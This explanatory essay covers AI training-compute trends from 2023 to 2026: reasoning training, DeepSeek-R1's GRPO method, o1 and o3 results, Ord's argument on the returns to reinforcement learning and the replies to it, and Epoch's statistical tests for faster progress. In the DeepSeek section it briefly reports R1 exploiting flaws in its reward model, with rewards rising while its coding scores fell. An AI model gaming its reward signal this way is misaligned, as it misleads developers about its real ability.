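OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it was the first whole-numbered GPT to use less training compute than the model before it. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. With reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can get the same result with $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

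This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller budget, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time. Reasoning training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and it needs good training problems, which people must first design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. According to Epoch, OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

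Epoch counts only the final training run. It thinks total development compute probably rose, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It is also unclear what to count. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute arguably belongs in the smaller model's total too.

The estimates for this period show how loosely compute and capability had come to be connected:

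| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about ten times GPT-4's | 138 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | over 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | about 3 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5's | 150 |

Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 was bigger still but performed only about as well as OpenAI's o3 (147), which had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". People who believed pretraining had stalled could fairly cite Grok 4, although it may only show that xAI's methods were behind its rivals'.

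Epoch expected the pause to end by itself. By one estimate, the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started with a hundredth of the compute used for pretraining would catch up in eight months. Further increases would then cost as much as bigger pretraining runs. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027.

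### What OpenAI's loss figures show

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of its base models, a measure that tmychow's reader had asked for. Base models are models that have finished pretraining but had no further training, and OpenAI calculated their loss on code they had not trained on. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released 33 months later. Losses fall again starting with GPT-5.3, released in February 2026, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is huge.

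GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat stretch. Its loss is close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. So people who thought OpenAI's products were gaining little from pretraining between 2023 and 2025 were right, and thezvi attributes nearly all progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. But the loss fell when OpenAI pretrained at a much larger scale, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that scale had stopped working.

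The figures also show the size of the later gains. GPT-4's log-perplexity of around 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct next token. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Microsoft has since reported 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base on the same test with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

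Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads OpenAI's chart as confirming his argument from the year before that pretraining was still improving but had become boring. He would like the same plot with training compute in place of dates. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether gains came from bigger runs or better recipes, and a developer can lower its loss on code by putting more code in the training mix. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict, so the flat stretch could hide some real progress. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts that, and the renewed fall in losses is consistent with what developers were doing in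 2026.

### Larger models return in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model larger than its Opus line, which had been its biggest. Mythos scores above the trend of earlier Claude models on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that this is roughly what to expect from the extra size and the time elapsed, and that the real break was the renewed ability to increase size. Scale may not explain the whole gain, since Anthropic credits research advances by its staff, the details of which it keeps secret.

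OpenAI was preparing a large model code-named Spud. Its president, Greg Brockman, called it "a new pre-train" in an interview for Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* and described "big model smell", the sense users get that a larger model understands them better. alby13 (2026), a blogger, reports Musk's claim that his company was training seven models at once in its Colossus 2 data centre. The largest had 10 trillion parameters, 20 times as many as Grok 4.20, and would take about two months to pretrain.

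These are developers' descriptions of their own products. No research organisation has published an estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model of 2026. In July, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, and Epoch's list of publications from 4 November to 3 December contains nothing newer on the question.

Nesov puts the largest pretraining run of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. That would be some 65 times GPT-4's compute, about the same step as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and would have come sooner than You expected. A comment on another forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, suggests that Mythos and Spud are plausibly the first models big enough to make good use of 10²⁷ operations. Both outside guesses depend on assumptions about model size, so they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's loss figures, but together with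 those figures they make it likely that pretraining is growing again.

The growth will probably be slower than it was up to GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* shows the capacity of the largest single data centre doubling every seven months. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes nearly four years.

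Text may run short before then. Sparse models do best with far more text per active parameter than the 20 tokens that suited Chinchilla, and Nesov uses 120 for the models of 2026. At that ratio, his 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations would train a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters on about 160 trillion tokens, more than half of the stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. For 2028 he expects runs of 2 × 10²⁸ operations on even sparser models, which would ideally use around 900 trillion tokens, but only about 200 trillion are available. Developers could repeat the text and build models larger than would otherwise be ideal, but Nesov is unsure how much of the benefit of the extra compute would remain.

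## Late 2024 to 2025: reasoning training

While the largest pretraining runs were no longer growing, OpenAI found another way to use compute. On 12 September 2024 it released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gain over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to reasoning training rather than a much larger training budget.

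OpenAI published o1's scores but not its methods. The fullest public account of reasoning training comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and competitive programming.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. They then trained it on questions in mathematics, coding and logic, chosen so that a program could check the answers. Their figures work out at roughly 200,000 questions. The training repeated a cycle:

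1. The model writes 16 different solutions to a question.
2. A program scores each solution. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, and runs computer code against test cases. Solutions also earn a reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers.
3. The training method compares each solution's score with the scores of the other 15.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the better solutions become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

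The run lasted 10,400 steps, each covering 512 solutions to 32 questions. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for its final answer and format. It skipped the usual stage of training on answers written by people, on the theory that human examples might stop the model from finding better methods.

The method in steps 3 and 4 is called GRPO, for group relative policy optimization. If solution i earned reward r_i, GRPO gives it an advantage of

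A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring the reward for format), and 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one solution were right, its advantage would be +3.87. If all 16 were right, or all were wrong, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question.

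This training can therefore improve a model on a question only if the model already solves it occasionally. If the model gets a question right 15% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one success about 93% of the time, but if it gets the question right 1% of the time, that falls to about 15%. This is one reason reasoning training works best on a well-pretrained model, and why developers need many questions that are neither too easy nor too hard.

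To update the model, GRPO takes the probability that the model now gives to solution i and divides it by the probability the model gave when it wrote that solution. Call this ratio ρ_i. Training then changes the parameters so as to raise

J = average over the 16 solutions of [ min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i) × A_i) − β × D_i ]

When A_i is positive, J rises if the solution becomes more probable. When A_i is negative, J rises if it becomes less probable. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which stops a single lucky solution from moving the model too far. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a good solution earned no further credit once it was 11 times as probable as when the model wrote it. The last term penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model:

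D_i = x − log(x) − 1

where x is the reference copy's probability for the solution divided by the current model's. D_i is zero when the two agree. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, a light penalty, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

### What the training changed

DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised that to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the easy levels reached 90% to 95% early in training and stayed there.

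The solutions also became much longer. Guo and colleagues counted words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. The word "wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. So at least some of R1-Zero's gain came from being allowed to use more inference compute, which matters for the dispute over what this stage achieved.

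Some of this ability may have come from pretraining. V3-Base's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think that pretrained models already have much of the potential for complex reasoning, which reinforcement learning brings out. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation. DeepSeek removed about six million possibly contaminated texts in mathematics alone, and R1 did far better than DeepSeek-V3 on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after the pretraining text was collected (78.8% against 43.2%).

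R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base with a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct worked solutions. It then trained on those solutions and 200,000 other examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. No program can check the answers for writing and conversation, so DeepSeek used a separate model, trained on preferences, to give the rewards. With longer training, these rewards kept rising while scores on competitive programming fell, because R1 was learning to exploit flaws in the reward model. DeepSeek therefore limited such rewards to the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps.

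### o1 and o3

The table shows o1's scores, from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), beside DeepSeek's. Each company compares its reasoning model with its own ordinary model. The companies used somewhat different test conditions, so scores are best compared within each pair. The AIME scores are for a single attempt at each question.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
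| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9% | 74% | 39% | 80% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 60% | 95% | 90% | 97% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 808 | 1,673 | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51% | 77% | 59% | 72% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88% | 91% | 89% | 91% |

DeepSeek-V3 starts higher on AIME than the 15.6% at which R1-Zero began, because V3 is the finished chat model and had already gone through ordinary post-training. The gains are large where the answer takes many steps and a program can check it, and small on MMLU, where the earlier models were already close to 90%. The gains on GPQA between GPT-4o and o1 also varied by subject, with accuracy rising by 33 points in physics, 24 in chemistry and 8 in biology, perhaps because the biology questions depend more on knowing facts. In OpenAI's tests, human judges preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin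 for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

R1 gained only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. Guo and colleagues say this is because such repairs are slow to test, which kept them from using much reinforcement learning on these tasks. Later in 2025, developers took on longer software tasks.

OpenAI also published two charts that became the main public evidence on how this training scales. They plot o1's AIME accuracy against the compute used in training and the compute used in answering, with compute on a logarithmic axis. In both charts the data lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. This resembles the diminishing but dependable returns that Kaplan and colleagues had found for pretraining, except that the straight line here is in test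 accuracy, which must flatten as it nears 100%.

A model can also use inference compute to make many attempts at a problem. On AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts and picked the best. OpenAI then trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under contest rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. Repeated attempts take a lot of compute for the accuracy they add, however. Going from one attempt to 64 added 9 points on AIME, whereas in OpenAI's chart a hundredfold increase in thinking time raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%.

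OpenAI announced o3 in late 2024 and released it in April 2025, about four months after the full version of o1. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, o3 used ten times more compute in both training and inference-time reasoning. It scored 83% on GPQA Diamond, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches o3 and o4-mini*. Its Codeforces rating of 2,706 is about a thousand points above o1's, but o3 could run its code in a terminal. The version announced in 2024 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI with very high inference compute. That version had trained on three quarters of the benchmark's public training set, according to Beebom's *OpenAI releases o3 o4 mini reasoning AI model*. Because OpenAI raised training and inference compute together, one can't tell from these scores which contributed more.

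### Why tenfold steps were cheap at first

A tenfold increase in reasoning training cost almost nothing in 2024, because developers had so far spent very little on it. Suppose reasoning training starts at 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and the developer keeps pretraining fixed and multiplies reasoning training by ten at each step:

| Step | Reasoning compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in total over the previous step |
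|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 4 | 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Two steps make reasoning compute 100 times larger but do not quite double total training compute. From the third step on, reasoning training accounts for nearly all of that total, so it can grow only as fast as total compute.

In its 2025 analysis *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Epoch AI expected reasoning compute to catch up with the largest training runs within a year or so, after which progress in reasoning models might slow. Reasoning compute had grown tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3, a pace that would amount to a thousandfold increase in a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year.

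The forecast depends on how small the starting share was. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains" and that companies were trying to scale this spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. For R1, Epoch used an estimate of about $1 million, 2 trillion generated tokens and 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 20% of the compute for pretraining V3. From that level, reasoning compute could grow only fivefold before it matched pretraining compute.

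DeepSeek's own figures are much lower. Guo and colleagues report that the R1-Zero run used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for 198 hours, and that R1-Zero, R1 and the worked solutions together cost $294,000. That is about 5% of the roughly $6 million that Epoch gives for pretraining V3. Even if every solution in the R1-Zero run had reached the maximum length, the total would have been about 210 billion tokens, well short of 2 trillion. The cheap phase thus had a factor of about 20 left instead of the 5 Epoch assumed, but at a growth rate of ten times every four months, this delays the end by only a couple of months.

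Other published recipes are a poor guide to training at the frontier. Epoch estimates that Nvidia used less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute on reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and that Microsoft used less than 0.01% for Phi-4-reasoning. Both models score well, but both had first learned from reasoning written by stronger models (R1 for Nvidia's, o3-mini for Microsoft's). Learning from a stronger model's reasoning takes much less compute than developing that ability without one, but this only helps developers who are catching up, not those trying to train the next o3. It also makes reasoning models harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests that the ordinary version of Grok 3 did so well on AIME because it, too, had trained on the output of reasoning models.

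xAI seems to have used up the cheap phase first. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning on its 200,000-GPU cluster "at pretraining scale", with training that was six times more compute-efficient than before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3 had, and the chart that xAI showed at the launch drew the two kinds of training as roughly equal in size. In terms of the table above, xAI had gone from step 1 to step 2 in less than five months. According to R&D World, co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more compute for reinforcement learning than any rival had used.

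xAI presented these figures at its own product launch, and nobody outside the company has checked them. If they are right, Grok 4's tie with o3 may mean that the returns to this kind of scaling were already shrinking, not just that xAI's methods were behind. The launch does support another of Epoch's worries, that suitable problems might run out before compute does. xAI needed what it called a massive data collection effort to extend its checkable problems beyond mathematics and code.

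### Ord's objection

Toby Ord argued in autumn 2025 that the gains from reasoning training had come at a cost that companies could not sustain. The fullest version of his argument, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, relies mainly on OpenAI's two charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's AIME accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore improved accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more training compute. In general, multiplying training compute by k is worth multiplying inference compute by about √k, so ten times the training is worth roughly three times the inference.

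Ord checked the pattern against later models. From early versions of o1 to o3, training compute rose tenfold four times, and accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or some 15 points per tenfold increase. OpenAI's charts also show o3 matching o1 with about a third of the tokens, as the formula predicts for ten times the training. GPT-5 also matched o3 with about a third of the tokens, which fits the formula only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not said whether it did, so this comparison is a weak test.

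A plausible reason for the poor returns is that a model learns something from every token it predicts in pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning it writes a whole solution and learns mainly whether the answer was right. The mathematical solutions in DeepSeek's training set average about 6,100 tokens. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

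He also argues that reasoning training mainly helps a model make good use of longer reasoning. In his comparison of two Anthropic models, the one with reasoning training was somewhat better at the same answer length, but it could also benefit from answers about 30 times longer, and the extra length accounted for most of the improvement. A company pays for training once and spreads that cost over all its users, but it pays for inference on every question. A reasoning model that cost 1% more to train might therefore cost 30 times more to run at its best, and AI companies already spent more on running models than on training them.

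By Ord's estimate, developers had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling their training bills. To match one step of the old GPT series, which took 100 times more pretraining, he estimated that a developer would need about 1,000 times more inference or a million times more reinforcement learning. Another millionfold increase in reinforcement learning would be far more expensive. For xAI, it would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size. Ord allowed for one or two more jumps from scaling reinforcement learning another 10 or 100 times, after which he expected inference to be the only kind of compute left to scale. His first version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October, had allowed for only one more jump.

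The one million figure is the weakest in the argument. It combines the exchange rate read off OpenAI's charts with a second rate, between pretraining and inference, which comes partly from a 2021 study of programs that play board games. Small errors in these rates become very large over that many tenfold steps.

### The replies

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that when a model can already do a task, increasing inference is often more efficient than increasing reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs well. But it disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that the costs will last.

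Epoch objects to reading slopes off a few points on a chart with no numbers on its axis. The missing numbers matter less now, because Ord's November version reproduces a labelled edition of the chart, which confirms that both axes cover a factor of 100. Epoch's stronger objection is that the slope may not stay the same. It cites a study in which a newer method, Scaled RL, gained accuracy more than twice as fast as GRPO as compute increased, though with far less compute than OpenAI uses. If the slope could also be doubled at OpenAI's scale, scaling up training would improve accuracy about as much as scaling up inference by the same factor. Epoch adds that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient while it was a small part of the total cost, and that much of the effort since o3 had gone into new subjects rather than further gains in mathematics and code.

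Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in one and a half to two years. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold over eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Developers cut costs with shorter reasoning, smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, more efficient software and better chips. Epoch acknowledges that these smaller models tend to be more brittle and that benchmarks overstate their ability, so the real fall in costs may be slower.

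Falling prices help people who need only last year's ability, but they are less help to people who need the best model available, because frontier models stay expensive. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects that if current trends continue, scarce compute will push up the price of frontier abilities, while everyday users move to smaller models that catch up fast.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research gives a different reply, that inference spending also rises because models do larger tasks. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $2 when a person would cost $100, and its successor does an eight-hour task for $16 when a person would cost $800. Inference spending per task has risen eightfold, but the model still costs 2% of what a person does, so the growth is sustainable. On this view, Ord's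 worry applies only when a developer buys performance by spending a larger share of the human cost. Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was not of that kind, with the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception.

The distinction is sound, but Redwood illustrates it with invented data and bases its view of 2025 on judgement rather than measurement. A reader proposed testing whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. If both doubled at the same pace, the inference cost per hour of human work would stay constant. Ord has looked at how the cost of METR's tasks changed as horizons grew, but Epoch notes that he included only models that were the best available at release, so his figures don't show how much cheaper each level of ability later became.

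Evidence from 2026 has undermined Ord's conclusion that inference was the only kind of compute left to scale, though it has done less to undermine his measurements. He had counted pretraining as stalled, but OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's Mythos suggest that gains from pretraining returned in 2026.

Larger pretraining runs also let developers do more reasoning training before it takes up a large share of their total compute. If Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations split evenly, about 2.5 × 10²⁶ went into reinforcement learning. Nesov puts the largest pretraining run of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, so a developer could match that with reinforcement learning five times larger than Grok 4's and only double its total compute. By Ord's exchange rate, five times the reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as letting a model think a little more than twice as long.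 A fivefold increase is useful, but far smaller than the thousandfold annual growth of the o1 and o3 period. It is unknown whether any company has gone that far, because no leading American developer has published how it divided its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in 2026.

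## Did progress speed up in 2024? The statistical tests

The evidence favours faster AI progress after early 2024, but it is much less clear how much faster, when the change began, and how much of it is due to reasoning models. Epoch AI has looked for a change of speed in its index three times, and METR's time horizons are a separate series. Reasoning training made models much better at mathematics and code, but that alone does not show that AI in general began to improve faster, since a large gain in one year may be a one-off jump.

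### A bend in April 2024

The simplest test compares a straight line with a bent one. For *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021, which gave 149 models, and kept only the 17 that set frontier records. It fitted two connected line segments, tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, about 1.85 times as fast.

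A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more freedom. Epoch allowed for this with the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

Here n is the number of records, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of values the fit can choose. Lower scores are better, and each extra value adds a penalty. The straight line has two such values (a starting level and a slope) and scored 48.8. The bent line has four (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend) and scored 43.6. The difference of 5.2 means the bend is about e^(5.2/2) ≈ 13.5 times better supported. The typical error falls from about 3.7 index points with the straight line to about 2.9 with the bent line.

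With only seventeen records, the AIC favours complicated fits too much. The usual correction for small samples, which adds 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1) to each score, cuts the ratio from 13.5 to about 4. Only six of the records come before the bend, and three of those came out within two months of each other in the winter of 2021–22. The scores of these early records are also imprecise. For example, Epoch's 90% interval for DeepMind's Gopher runs from 82 to 110.

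Epoch also resampled the data 2,000 times and refitted both lines. The bent line scored better in 90% of the resamples on the AIC, and in about 80% on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters more heavily. The 90% interval for the speed-up ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, so some speed-up is likely but its size is uncertain. The date of the bend is even less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

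Ho and colleagues had found much the same thing in the paper behind the index. Their slopes before and after April 2024 convert to about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year on today's scale. Both analyses use Epoch's collection of benchmark scores, so they amount to one finding. Ho and colleagues had decided to call a change an acceleration only if the slope at least doubled, and theirs rose 1.95-fold. When they tested their procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence should then confirm.

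In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) call the April 2024 bend statistically significant and treat it as independent evidence that AI advances through long pauses and sudden leaps. But a bend is a change in slope rather than a leap. Its date also matches none of the events they use to separate their epochs, such as the launches of GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1.

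### Eight curves and four metrics

Progress can speed up smoothly as well as at a bend, but Epoch AI's first test did not compare the two. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore fitted eight curves to each of four metrics. In the formulas, y is the metric, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
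| Straight line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a new slope, or both |
| Line with at most one bend | Two segments, if the data justify the second | A constant rate that may change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | A rate that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises steadily |
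| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | A rate that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | A rate that becomes infinite at t₀ |

The four metrics were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index that Epoch built from competition problems and FrontierMath, and an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Because Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line on that metric means that the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, and an exponential curve means that the doubling speeds up.

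Epoch judged the curves by how well they forecast data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, compared the forecasts with the scores that followed, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the root mean square error over the next six months. For example, if a curve forecast 140 and 143 for two models that scored 142 and 147, the errors would be 2 and 4, and the root mean square error would be √((4 + 16) / 2) ≈ 3.2. This method penalises curves that fit the noise in past data.

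Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a burst of releases can look like faster progress. One version used every frontier record, one used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two used daily values. Epoch then dropped one data point (or a tenth of the daily data) at a time to see whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few observations. The conclusions were similar in all four versions.

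Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, several smoothly accelerating curves also forecast well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* raises a similar problem with METR's series alone.

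The winning fit also had an advantage, since Epoch gave it a label for which models were reasoning models. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have known that the next records would come from a new kind of model. The good score is therefore strong evidence that the label helps predict a model's ability, but weaker evidence that anyone could have seen the change coming or that the two lines will stay straight. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also separates reasoning gains from those of base models, but forecasts that the reasoning gains will level off.

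### Fourteen points a year against six

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the comparison, this time excluding models from before 2023. Reasoning models had set 13 records within their group, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the line through those records rises by 14.2 points a year. The other models had set 10 within theirs, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and their line rises by 6.4 points a year (Epoch rounds the slopes to 14 and 6). The data stop at 1 September, before the reports of a further speed-up that November.

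The slope for reasoning models is fairly robust. Leaving out o1-mini, the first and lowest point, changes it only from 14.2 to 13.9. The slope for other models depends heavily on GPT-4, as one can see by refitting the line to Epoch's published scores:

| Records used for the non-reasoning line | Points a year | Speed-up implied by 14.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6.4 | 2.2 times |
| All ten, plus Kimi K2 | 7.0 | 2.0 times |
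| All ten, with GPT-4 lowered to 122 | 8.2 | 1.7 times |
| Nine, without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 1.3 times |

Adding Kimi K2 makes little difference. The third row uses GPT-4's approximate score under Epoch's November method, and is only a rough guide because the new method changed other scores too. The last row matters most. After GPT-4, the record score barely rose for almost a year, and non-reasoning models then gained 11 points over the following year. A single line through both periods has a slope of about 6 points a year, although the models never improved at that rate for long.

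Leaving GPT-4 out is also questionable, because the flat year really happened. Epoch's earlier test included older models, so its baseline did not start at GPT-4, and it found a rate of 8.3. Reasonable choices give a speed-up of between 1.3 and 2.2 times, and the middle of that range seems more likely than either end.

### The size of the reasoning jump

Epoch's September 2026 table lists o1, dated 17 December 2024, with a score of 142.7. The best non-reasoning model at the time was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released six days earlier, at 135.2. At the old rate of about 6 points a year, non-reasoning models would have needed about 15 months to close the 7.5-point gap.

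That number is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the models compared and the rate assumed for the earlier period.

| Comparison | Reasoning | Non-reasoning | Gap | Months at 6 points a year | Months at 10.8 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 142.7 | 135.2 | 7.5 | 15 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 139.7 | 133.1 | 6.6 | 13 | 7 |
| Epoch's two trend lines on 12 September 2024 | 137.3 | 132.6 | 4.7 | 9 | 5 |

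The two DeepSeek models come closest to a controlled comparison, because the company built both on the same base model. The 6.6-point gap between them doesn't come from a larger pretraining run, though it includes the benefit of R1's much longer answers. The gap between the trend lines is smaller because it is measured at the start of the reasoning era, before the lines had time to move apart.

Benchmark noise cannot explain the gap, because the bottom of Epoch's interval for o1 is 4 points above the top of its interval for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The jump is therefore better established than the change of slope. Showing the jump requires only a few models released at about the same time, whereas the change of slope depends on how one draws a line through 2023.

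### Why the bend comes before o1

The best-fitting bend comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Even the latest date in Epoch's interval for the bend, 19 August, is before that release. If reasoning models caused the speed-up, the test appears to have dated it too early.

Progress picked up before reasoning models were available. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, the record rose by 3.5 points in less than four months, a rate of more than 11 points a year. Developers were improving their data and post-training at the time, and competing models were finally passing GPT-4.

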